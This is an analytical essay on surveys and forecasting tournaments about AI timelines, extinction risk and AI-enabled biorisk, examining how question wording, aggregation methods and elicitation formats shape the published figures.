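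This series of questions cannot be the full explanation either, because respondents' estimates for individual jobs already conflicted with their estimates for tasks, and they gave those job estimates before being asked to think of the last job to be automated. In 2023 they expected surgeons and AI researchers to become automatable later than they expected machines to do every task, although surgery and AI research are made up of tasks. The gap was very large in 2016, when respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected machines to do every task in 30 years but to replace AI researchers in 109.

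Respondents also forecast that solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics would take 27 years, three years longer than their forecast for every task. Perhaps people asked about every task imagine one very capable machine and estimate when it will arrive, without going through the hardest things it would have to do. If so, the early date for tasks would be as suspect as the late date for occupations.

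Grace and colleagues add two possible explanations from their own trials of the questions. Respondents may think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". They may also take full automation to mean that employers have replaced their workers, even though the question's wording rules this out. The two sets of questions differed in all these ways at once, so we can't tell from the survey how much each difference contributed. To find out, researchers would have to change one feature at a time, for example by giving some respondents the occupation question without the job questions before it.

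A third method gave a result close to the task forecast. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own research area had covered since they joined it. If an area had covered a third of the distance in six years, the remaining two-thirds would take another 12 years at the same speed. The median projection was 19 years. These projections assume steady progress, although most respondents thought that progress had sped up. Also, reaching human-level performance in most research areas is not the same as reaching it at everything.

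Published work reports the task figure much more often than the occupation figure. Of 20 articles Adamczewski examined that cite the 2023 results, seven reported at least one of the two dates. Six gave only the task date (2047), one gave both, and none gave only the occupation date (2116).

### Thirteen years in one year

Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the year by which researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task moved only from 2061 to 2060. Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, it moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. The 50% date for automating every occupation moved 26 years later between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then 48 years earlier in the 2023 survey.

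The shift between 2022 and 2023 is too large to be sampling noise. Grace and colleagues compared fixed-probabilities respondents in the two surveys, leaving out the most extreme answers. The average estimated wait until a 50% chance of machines doing every task was 12.5 years shorter in 2023, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7.6 to 17.4 years. The fixed-years form produced later dates, but even its 2023 estimate of 34 years was below the combined 2022 estimate of 37 years.

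AI Impacts kept the wording of the task question in 2023 but added new questions and altered the order and flow of the survey, which may have influenced the answers somewhat. The researchers also changed how they recorded "never". In 2022 they replaced it with the longest time that any other respondent had given, and in 2023 with 100 million years. A larger number could only make the 2023 date later, so it cannot explain an earlier one.

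The sample also changed, because the 2023 survey covered four new venues. But researchers who had published at the two original conferences differed from the others by only about three months on the task question and six years on the occupation question, where the overall shift was 48 years. A change in the mix of regions could have had a modest effect. About 31% of respondents in 2016 had been undergraduates in Asia, compared with about 39% of those who answered the task question in 2023. Respondents from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years sooner than the others in 2023, so this change would bring the average forward by roughly a year.

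That leaves the news as the most likely cause of most of the shift. OpenAI launched ChatGPT between the two surveys, and the forecasts for individual tasks partly fit this explanation. Among fixed-probabilities respondents, the expected wait fell by about six years for AI to write a bestseller and by five for it to give good answers to questions without a definite answer. The forecasts for folding laundry and assembling LEGO sets hardly moved. However, the forecast for a two-legged robot winning a 5-kilometer race also came more than three years closer. With nearly 40 comparisons, a few should look significant by chance.

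The average forecast for the 32 tasks in both surveys moved only one year earlier, and 11 of the 32 moved later. Most of these tasks were already expected in less than ten years, so their dates had little room to move earlier. More surprisingly, 15 of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared with the 2016 survey had later dates in the newer surveys. For some tasks, a later date was almost unavoidable. In 2016, respondents expected AI to beat the best players of the game Angry Birds within three years. Anyone who gave a date in 2022 had to choose one after 2019, even if AI could already do it.

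Forecasts have also moved this far in the opposite direction. In 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues resurveyed people who had answered the 2016 survey, and reported the results in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). The respondents' combined 50% date for high-level machine intelligence had moved from 2062 to 2076. The same people answered both times, so a change in respondents cannot explain the shift. The near-identical dates from 2016 and 2022 therefore do not prove that opinion stayed the same in between. Someone who saw only the 2016 and 2019 answers might have concluded that researchers were becoming steadily more skeptical.

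### Four questions about extinction

The surveys also included questions about catastrophe. In 2023 every respondent was asked to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist and to divide 100% among five possible long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Most were also asked directly for the probability of human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, in one of three versions that differed in the cause or the deadline.

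| Question in 2023 | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" as one of five outcomes | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Grace and colleagues call the answers mostly consistent, which is fair for a question this hard, but not all the differences are in the direction logic requires.

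AI advances could cause extinction through loss of control or in other ways, such as terrorists using AI to design a virus. The probability of extinction from loss of control should therefore be no higher than the probability from AI advances in general, but its median estimate was twice as high. The mean was only about a fifth higher. People often answer in round numbers, so a fairly small change in opinion can move a median from 5% to 10%. Even so, the difference between the means is about 2.7 times its standard error, which chance would rarely produce. The 2022 survey also found a higher estimate for loss of control, and naming a specific possibility had a similar effect in laboratory experiments.

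Adding a 100-year deadline lowered the mean slightly, as it should, but the difference could be due to chance. If the difference is real, its small size suggests that respondents who expect a catastrophe mostly expect it within a century.

The question with five outcomes produced the lowest mean, 9%, possibly because of its format. According to support theory, naming four alternatives to the catastrophe should lower the answer. An equal split also gives each of five outcomes only 20%, compared with 50% for a yes-or-no question. Without these effects, one might expect a higher number than for the direct questions, because "extremely bad" seems to cover more than extinction and the question assumes that high-level machine intelligence will exist, though it leaves out catastrophes caused by weaker AI.

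The choice of question affects whether researchers seem to have become less worried after ChatGPT's release. On the question with five outcomes, the share of researchers who gave "extremely bad" a probability of at least 10% fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, and the mean probability fell from 14% to 9%. The mean rose from 15.7% to 16.2% on the question about AI advances in general, and fell from 20.5% to 19.4% on the question about loss of control. The medians did not change on any of these questions.

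Reusing a question does not guarantee a fair comparison. The median estimate for "extremely bad" outcomes was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, but 2% in the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues. The lower figure may reflect calmer researchers or different respondents, because the 2019 survey drew a new sample from a different year's conference authors. For the timing question, the 2019 survey also re-interviewed people from 2016, which avoids this problem because only the date changed.

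Some changes in wording made no measurable difference. Grace and colleagues asked how much society should prioritize AI safety research and gave examples of it. In 2023, half of the respondents saw an additional example about reducing bias in AI models, which might have made the field seem broader or more practical. The two groups gave almost the same answers.

### How much depends on the averaging

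The surveys' headline dates also depend on choices the researchers make after collecting the answers. Adamczewski reanalyzed the 2023 timing data to find out which of these choices matter.

The combined forecast barely changed when Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that match every answer exactly. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually cannot pass through all three of a respondent's points, and it sometimes fits one of them very badly. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the chance on the fitted curve was 99.98%. Most of the original curves were acceptable, though, and the bad ones had little effect on an average over so many people.

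The choice of how to combine the curves matters more. Suppose five experts give probabilities of 1%, 2%, 5%, 60% and 90% for the same year. Their mean is about 32% and their median is 5%. The mean is higher because it gives weight to the two people who expect the event soon, while the median is the middle person's answer. Adamczewski found a similar division in opinions about occupations. For 2080 and 2100, one large group of respondents had probabilities near zero and another had probabilities near 100%.

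Another common method takes the geometric mean of the odds instead of averaging the probabilities, which gives answers near 0% or 100% more influence. If two experts say 1% and 10%, the ordinary mean is 5.5% and the odds-based mean is about 3.2%. If the first expert says 0.1% instead, the ordinary mean falls only to about 5%, while the odds-based mean falls to about 1%. This difference could matter a lot for rare risks. Adamczewski could not use the method here because many respondents gave a probability of exactly 0% or 100%, and a single such answer would determine the result.

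He prefers to take the median, and he combines the task and occupation answers with equal weight.

| Method | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks only, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations only, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Tasks and occupations together, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His recalculation of the occupation date, 2110, is slightly earlier than the published 2116.) The year 2843 in the table reflects a minority of respondents who thought that automating every occupation would take an extremely long time, not a typical respondent's expectation. The average probability can reach 80% only when few respondents still think the event very unlikely. The median is not affected by how extreme that minority is, so the combined forecast covers a much narrower range of years.

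The same survey therefore supports a headline date of 2047, 2073 or 2110. Adamczewski, who used the median, has "very low" confidence that it improves on the mean. He chose it mainly because it gives the same result whether it is applied to probabilities or to years.

His case for merging tasks and occupations is practical. If a report gives two dates, people will quote the one they like, as the citation counts suggest. Grace and colleagues had already merged the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, so refusing to merge any others would be inconsistent. The objection is that 2073 is a compromise between two questions that respondents treated as different, so it may not describe anyone's answer to either. It also hides a 69-year gap between the two answers, which readers should know about. A report could avoid both problems by giving the two separate dates beside the combined one.

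Adamczewski's advice to report two points on the curve is easier to accept. He suggests saying that experts think full automation is 20% likely by 2048 and 80% likely by 2103. He also shows that the experts differ widely, with the middle half of individual forecasts for 2048 running from 1% to 60%. Some of this spread comes from the wording, because respondents did not all answer the same question. The narrow band around the average curve in the published graphs showed only how precisely the survey had measured the average, but a casual reader could mistake it for agreement among experts.

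### A survey without the gap

The twofold gap between question forms does not appear in every survey of AI researchers. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults in May 2024 when an AI system would have subjective experience, meaning the ability to perceive and feel from its own point of view. The researchers had published in the same year and at the same venues as those in the 2023 survey. Again, some respondents estimated probabilities for given years, and others estimated years for given probabilities.

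The team fitted a curve to each person's answers, pooled the researchers with the public, and compared the 50% dates from the two forms. They found no significant difference (p = 0.88). The sample was large enough that they would probably have detected a twofold gap like the one in 2023, unless the gap ran in opposite directions for researchers and the public.

The researchers' raw answers still suggest a difference between the two forms, but its direction changes with the date. On the fixed-probabilities form, the median dates were 2030 for a 10% chance, 2050 for 50% and 2100 for 90%. A straight line between the first two points gives about 18% for 2034, while the median on the fixed-years form was slightly higher, at 25%. For 2100, the fixed-years median was lower, at 70% instead of 90%.

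The lower figure for 2100 fits the idea that fixed-years questions let respondents express more doubt. Respondents to the fixed-probabilities form could not choose "never", and Dreksler and colleagues warn that this may have made its dates too early. Asked separately, the researchers gave a median 10% chance that AI would never have subjective experience, which is hard to express on a form that asks for the year when the chance reaches 90%.

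The years also differed, with the 2023 survey asking about 10, 20 and 40 years ahead and Dreksler and colleagues asking about 2024, 2034 and 2100. The events differed in kind as well, since researchers have benchmarks for machine performance but no accepted test for subjective experience. Any of these differences could have removed the gap. Until someone varies them separately, it is unsafe to halve a fixed-years forecast to estimate what the other form would have produced, even for the same population of experts.

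## The 2022 tournament on existential risk

The surveys of AI researchers collected fairly quick answers from thousands of people, most of whom had not thought much about the questions. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, ran a much longer exercise with far fewer people. From June to October, 169 participants in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament made forecasts, argued about them and revised them. Williams, who wrote up some of the results with the institute, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The institute's full report also lists 80 experts, but its summary page, *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, reverses the two numbers.

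Superforecasters are people who were among the most accurate in past forecasting tournaments. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes the contest that made them well known, which a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Most questions were about geopolitical events less than a year away, such as whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill anyone in 2013. The agency chose questions for which reasonable estimates fell between 10% and 90%. The experts in the 2022 tournament worked on AI, nuclear weapons, biological risks, climate change or long-run risks in general. Neither group had a track record on events that are both very rare and decades away.

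### Four months of argument

In the first stage, participants made their forecasts alone. In the second, superforecasters and experts worked in separate teams and could change their forecasts. The institute then merged the teams so that each had both superforecasters and experts. In the last stage, each merged team saw another team's forecasts and arguments, and its members could revise once more. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the participants debated 59 questions. The institute later counted 172, apparently because it had asked many of the questions for several dates.

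Good long-run forecasts were difficult to reward because a bet about human extinction by 2100 cannot be settled soon enough to motivate the people making it, and if extinction happened, nobody would be alive to collect the winnings. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), a proposal written before the tournament, attributes stalled debates about the long term to the lack of a reliable way to weigh conflicting claims. In addition to rewarding accuracy, the organisers therefore offered bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive arguments and correctly predicted other participants' forecasts.

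The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) reports that the participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. This is weak support for the lower estimates, because someone with typical views can predict other people's forecasts by consulting their own opinion, and more than half of these participants were superforecasters, who tended to give low estimates.

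The table shows the final medians. Those for AI come from an interview with Ezra Karger, the institute's research director (Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). In the rows for AI and nuclear war, the experts are specialists in that subject.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10% of humanity dies within five years | 9% | 20% |
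| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Human extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |

The institute notes that the two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, measured in percentage points. For extinction, however, the ratios were similar. The experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters' for AI and about seven times for nuclear war.

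The organisers had expected months of discussion to bring the groups together. Morris, in a paper written with the institute about its plans for later research, reports that participants disagreed nearly as much at the end as at the beginning on the most disputed questions. On AI, the experts went from 6% to 3%, while the superforecasters went from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap in percentage points about halved, but the experts' estimate was still about 8 times the superforecasters', down from 12 times. Karger puts little weight on this movement. The news could have caused it, and the test that found it statistically significant treats the forecasts as independent, which they can hardly have been after months of shared discussion.

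Fatigue may have contributed to the disagreement. In the comments below the institute's announcement, one participant recalls spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics. Another says that by the time the two groups met, people had been working on the tournament for months and no longer had to post in the forum. Of the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who took part were also an unusual sample. About 42% had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which existential risk is a major concern, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The tournament's 3% can therefore show what these experts thought, but it isn't a good estimate for AI researchers in general. Fatigue and an unusual sample cannot fully explain the disagreement, though. In a later and more tightly organised Forecasting Research Institute project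 with 22 people, the concerned side put the risk of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 20% and the skeptical side at 0.12%.

Participants made their last revisions on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The tournament's AI estimates therefore don't reflect that launch, which probably moved the forecasts in the AI Impacts survey by 13 years.

### One in 20 or one in 15 million

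Alongside the tournament, the institute surveyed college graduates it had recruited online, mostly from the UK and the US. Their median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5%, and their median for extinction caused by AI was 2%. Both figures lay between those of the superforecasters and the experts. Karger first wondered whether the institute had learned anything from the tournament that it could not have learned by asking random people on the internet.

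The institute then asked the same people for their estimates in a different format. It gave them a list of events with known probabilities, such as the lifetime chance of dying from lightning (1 in 300,000), and asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". This time the median estimate was 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

The first answer, a 5% chance of extinction, was 750,000 times the second, 1 in 15 million. In a world of 8 billion people, the first is equivalent to 400 million expected deaths and the second to about 530. A government that based its spending on the first estimate would treat extinction as the most urgent problem in the world, but it might spend more on road safety if it used the second.

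However, the ratio between the two risks hardly changed. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes on the first form and 50% on the second. Slovic and colleagues describe a similar result in death-rate experiments, where the format changed the numbers much more than their order.

The institute switched from percentages to odds and added the examples at the same time, so it is unclear how much each change contributed to the drop. Either could have a large effect. Writing 1 in 15 million as a percentage takes five zeros after the decimal point before any other digit, and few people write such numbers. One reader of the announcement suggested that people mostly see percentages between 1 and 99, and see odds when they hear about lotteries. Forensic clinicians also gave lower estimates in frequencies than in percentages, though the difference was far smaller than a factor of 750,000.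 The examples contained several tiny numbers that could serve as anchors. They were also informative, since someone who learns that lightning kills 1 person in 300,000 may realise that 5% is a very large probability.

A follow-up test suggests that the example probabilities influenced at least some respondents' estimates. When the institute removed the lowest probabilities from the list, several people chose the lowest one that remained. Karger thinks they may have a poor sense of small probabilities, or they may just want to convey that the risk is very low. In the second case, they use the number only to mean "very low", and which number they give depends on the list.

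Percentages can work this way too. Karger recalls a podcast interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about the risk of AI causing human extinction. When pressed for a number, she said "maybe like 15%".

To separate the two causes, researchers would need to randomly assign people to four groups, answering in either percentages or odds, with or without the examples. Each person would also answer only once, which matters because asking for the same probability again may suggest that the first answer was wrong.

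For policy, it matters more whether the tournament's participants would have reacted in the same way, because theirs are the estimates people cite. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, thought they were probably less affected, because most of the experts already had considered views on these risks and superforecasters are more practised with probabilities than the public. This is plausible, and it fits the earlier experiments, in which knowledge weakened the effect of wording but did not remove it. Another reader replied that the effect is so large that even people who were less affected could change their estimates a lot. The change of form might have lowered the superforecasters' estimates by a factor of only 1,000 and the experts' by 10,000. The medians for AI would then be about 1 in 260,000 and 1 in 330,000, and most of the well-known disagreement between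 the two groups would be gone.

When Karger gave the interview in 2024, the institute had not tried the second form on experts or superforecasters. It had begun an experiment on rare events with known frequencies, such as unusual causes of death. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking produce more accurate answers than others, but Karger did not know whether this would hold up. He demonstrated the idea on his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, who first estimated the chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting at below 1 in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000. One person's guess proves little, but the example raised her estimate, so examples do not always lower answers.

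Morris describes further plans to ask forecasters only whether a risk is higher or lower than a known one, and to test them in simulated worlds where the true probabilities are known. She explains that estimates of small probabilities are so unstable because people usually treat a very unlikely event as impossible, but give it too much weight once asked to consider it. In 2025 the institute still listed methods for low-probability forecasts among its future work.

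Other researchers already use the tournament's numbers. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* treats them as the "gold standard" for future biological catastrophes, and puts the burden of proof on anyone who rejects them as a default. It gives good reasons: the forecasters included many people with strong records, and they had access to experts and incentives to do well. But the form of the questions could still have affected their answers, and nobody has measured that effect in this group. Karger advises people who use the tournament's numbers in such models to widen the uncertainty around them.

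### When the argument itself may be wrong

The experiment on the public does not show which of the two answers is closer to the truth. However, *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives a general reason to distrust extremely small probabilities.

Suppose a report concludes that the chance of some catastrophe is one in a billion. Its authors have calculated the chance of the catastrophe *if their argument is sound*. The argument might contain a mistake, so the probability that a reader should believe has two parts:

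P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Here X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound. Suppose the argument has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed and, if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The second part of the formula is then one in a million, and the total is just over that. The reader's probability is a thousand times the report's, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

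One in a thousand is a low estimate of the chance that the report is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite research estimating that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. The flaw can be in the background theory, the model built from it, or the calculations. If each of these has a 99.9% chance of being adequate given that the ones before it are, the whole argument has a 99.7% chance of being adequate. Even simple mistakes are common. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

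Extra uncertainty might just as well lower a probability of 40% as raise it. But when an estimate is one in a billion, there is almost no room below it, so practically any other value is higher. Ord and colleagues accept that some doubt always remains, because every new argument might be flawed as well. However, a second, independent argument for the same conclusion reduces that doubt, since both arguments would have to be wrong.

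The formula changes the lower answer in the institute's survey much more than the higher ones. Someone who believes the risk of extinction is 1 in 15 million might allow a 1% chance that their reasoning has missed something important, in which case the risk would be 1 in 1,000. Their estimate should then rise to about 1 in 100,000, or 150 times as much. The same allowance for error lowers the experts' 3% for AI to 2.97%.

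This does not show that the public's 5% is right, since it could be far too high for other reasons. The formula also needs a probability for the catastrophe if the argument is flawed, which Ord and colleagues admit is usually even harder to estimate than the chance of a flaw. If that probability is 1 in a million instead of 1 in 1,000, the correction changes 1 in 15 million only to about 1 in 13 million. Whoever estimates it will also answer on a form that uses percentages or odds. The argument therefore shows that nobody should quote 1 in 15 million as a measured risk without saying how the reasoning behind it could fail, but a better figure would require another expert judgement.

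### The first 38 outcomes

By the middle of 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) compares them with the forecasts. The largest surprises were about AI. AI systems scored much higher than the participants had expected on the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). In July 2025, AI also reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students.

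| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The Olympiad result alone does not prove that 2.3% was a bad forecast, because about two in every 100 events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 2.3% chance should happen. If someone makes many such forecasts and none of the events happen, the forecasts were too high.

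Several surprises in the same direction are harder to attribute to chance than one. If the four outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' probability for all of them together would be 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023, or about 1 in 32,000. For the experts it would be about 1 in 500. But they were not independent, because the same advances in language models helped with all four. Someone who thought AI progress would speed up either everywhere or nowhere could consistently give the four results together a probability as high as that of the least likely one, which is about 1 in 43 for the superforecasters and 1 in 12 for the experts. The true figures must lie between these extremes, so both groups were either rather unlucky or, more likely, too cautious about AI. Selection may also have contributed, because the institute had 38 outcomes to look through and the worst few of any 38 will look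 bad, though AI benchmarks are a natural group to examine.

The experts gave the Olympiad result 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters did, so the result favours the experts' view of AI progress by 3.7 to 1. All four results together would favour that view by about 65 to 1 if they were independent, but by much less if they all reflected a single surprise about language models.

On climate technology, both groups made the opposite mistake and overestimated progress. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. For machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air, the superforecasters' median was 0.32 million tonnes a year and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

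In both fields, the experts had expected faster progress than the superforecasters, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. The results do not support a general rule that specialists forecast their own field best, or that generalists correct for specialists' enthusiasm. Across all the questions that had come due, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Forecasting Research Institute staff describe this as parity between superforecasters and experts.

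Both groups did far better on short-run forecasts than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. The public's 5% estimate for extinction therefore seems less reassuring. It looked just like the experts' estimate, so producing a plausible-looking estimate of extinction risk evidently requires little forecasting skill.

Individual participants did not beat two simple methods, assuming no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that these medians beat the assumption of no change, but they did not beat the trend line. The institute attributes the success of the simple methods partly to the questions, many of which were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Good scores on such questions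 mostly go to people who expect little to change, and those people would also score well in every year before a catastrophe.

### From 2025 to 2100

The organisers had hoped to use short-run accuracy to decide whose long-run estimates to trust. If the people who forecast 2025 most accurately had also given the lowest estimates of extinction risk, or the highest, that would have been a reason to give their estimates more weight. But the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between accuracy and estimates of the various long-run risks, and none was statistically significant.

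Some of the long-run estimates may still be better than others, because the test was not very sensitive. The groups differed little in accuracy, which made any correlation with their risk estimates hard to detect, and many of the questions had little to do with what divided the participants. Morris points out that experts and superforecasters often agreed about the short run while disagreeing strongly about extinction. If both groups give an event a 30% chance, the outcome can't show which group forecasts better.

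Extinction forecasts are almost impossible to score. A forecaster who gives a disaster a 1% chance gives a 99% chance that it won't happen, and one who gives it 6% gives a 94% chance that it won't. If the disaster doesn't happen, the result favours the first forecaster by only 99 to 94. If 50 independent disasters with the same forecasts all failed to happen, the evidence would favour the first forecaster by about 13 to 1, but nobody can collect 50 independent outcomes for human extinction.

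The surprises about AI are a better reason for superforecasters to reconsider their estimates, but how much the estimates should change depends on why they were low. Suppose a superforecaster reached 0.38% by multiplying a 19% chance that extremely capable AI arrives in time to matter this century by a 2% chance that it then causes extinction. If this person triples the first number because of the benchmark results, the estimate rises to 1.14%, still well below the experts' 3%. A superforecaster who had already assumed that such AI would arrive, and trusted people to control it, would have little reason to change the estimate.

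More of the questions come due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%, so the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1 if he has, but the superforecasters by only 99 to 91 if he has not.

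## Forecasts of AI-assisted epidemics

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a later survey on how language models might change the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic. According to TIME, participants answered between December 2024 and February 2025. When the institute published the results in July 2025, something that most participants had expected after 2030 had already happened. Most of the tournament's questions, by contrast, will take years or decades to settle.

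### The panel and its estimates

The panel had 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. The experts included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories and researchers at biosecurity think tanks, and 78% had a doctorate. Twenty-seven of the experts reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and the rest in one of the two. Some had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity, but the institute does not list AI among their fields.

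Participants estimated the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then gave conditional forecasts, which are probabilities that assume something else has happened. The institute described 13 scenarios in which AI had reached a certain level on some evaluation in the first quarter of 2026. In separate questions, it asked participants to suppose that AI had enabled many non-experts to make live influenza virus, and then to suppose that safeguards were in place as well.

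| What the experts assumed | Median risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| Nothing further (the baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and on orders of genetic material | 0.4% |

If these rates held for ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 3% at the baseline rate and 14% at 1.5% a year. The superforecasters' answers were similar to the experts'.

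The safeguards in the last row are protections against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals), a requirement that developers keep their leading models' weights private, and laws that make sellers of synthetic genetic material screen customers and orders. Together they remove about nine-tenths of the added risk in the influenza scenario. The experts did not give the 0.4% for the scenario about the test, so a reader should not subtract it from the 1.5%. The 0.4% also depends on the screening laws, and TIME reported when the survey came out that sellers had no legal duty to screen.

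The table's median estimate is slightly lower for half of non-experts actually making a virus than for a model doing well on a test, which is odd because the first sounds much more dangerous. With only 46 experts, the difference may be noise. Some experts may also have taken the test result as a sign of rapid progress in AI generally, with worse to come by 2028. Several of the other capabilities raised the estimate by a similar amount, so many experts may have written "a bit over 1%" for anything alarming.

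### Expected after 2030, measured in April 2025

The troubleshooting test is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about problems in laboratory work. Its makers include SecureBio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their specialties, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% on the whole test. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that o3 beat 94% of the virologists on matched questions.

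To meet the survey's threshold, a model had to match the best of five teams, a higher standard than matching the average virologist. Most participants thought this would happen after 2030, but when the institute and SecureBio measured it in April 2025, o3 had already reached that level. The wait was at most about four months, rather than the five years or more that these participants had expected. Models had probably also reached a second capability in the survey, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

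Part of the forecasters' error was about what models could already do. SecureBio dates the first models that outperformed individual virologists to February 2024, ten months before the survey began. A forecaster who had known that would probably not have predicted that models would take until the 2030s to match the best team. But the test's makers did not release their results until April 2025, so participants could not have looked them up.

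This mistake does not automatically discredit the risk estimates. In a conditional forecast, a biologist can judge the effects of a capability without predicting when it will arrive, and these experts knew much more about biology than about AI timelines. The institute's researchers told TIME that the results as a whole were still ominous.

The mistake makes the 1.5% harder to interpret, though. An expert who expects a capability in the 2030s may imagine it arriving along with everything else AI might do by then, such as planning a project from start to finish. If a model from early 2025 can pass the test without those other abilities, it meets the condition as written, but under different circumstances from those the expert had in mind.

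### What to do with the two numbers

An expert's overall estimate should be the average of the risk if a condition is met and the risk if it is not, weighted by the chance of each, as in Ord and colleagues' formula for flawed arguments. Suppose an expert gives the two median figures, 0.3% overall and 1.5% if a model matches the best team by early 2026. If the expert thinks there is a 10% chance of that happening, that case contributes 0.15 percentage points to the overall estimate. The other case must contribute the remaining 0.15 points, so the expert puts the risk at about 0.17% if no model matches the best team by then.

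Once C has happened, the 0.17% no longer applies, and the expert should start from 1.5%. In the 0.3% baseline, 90% of the weight was on a future in which models had not yet reached this level. That case had been ruled out by April 2025, so quoting the baseline after that date as the experts' view of the current risk is misleading.

The formula also implies that an expert who gives 0.3% and 1.5% cannot consistently give C more than a 20% chance, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. Most participants expected the test result to come after 2030, so their answers are consistent on this point.

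The 1.5% estimate is only a starting point, because the experts assumed one new fact and much else has changed since. The level was reached almost a year earlier than in the scenario, which gives people more time to misuse it before 2028 and should, if anything, raise the estimate, while new safeguards should lower it. The simplest remedy is to ask the experts again when a condition is met.

TIME opened its article by reporting that human-caused pandemics could be five times more likely than a year earlier. The experts' estimates were for 2028, however, and o3's abilities were the same before and after SecureBio published its score, so the change in April 2025 was mainly in what people knew.

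The factor of five is also a ratio between two medians, so it may not match how much the typical expert's estimate rose. For example, three experts' estimates might rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, from 0.3% to 1.5%, and from 2% to 3%. The median would rise fivefold, but the individual estimates would rise by factors of 2, 5 and 1.5, so the typical expert's estimate would only double.

### What a test score was worth in the laboratory

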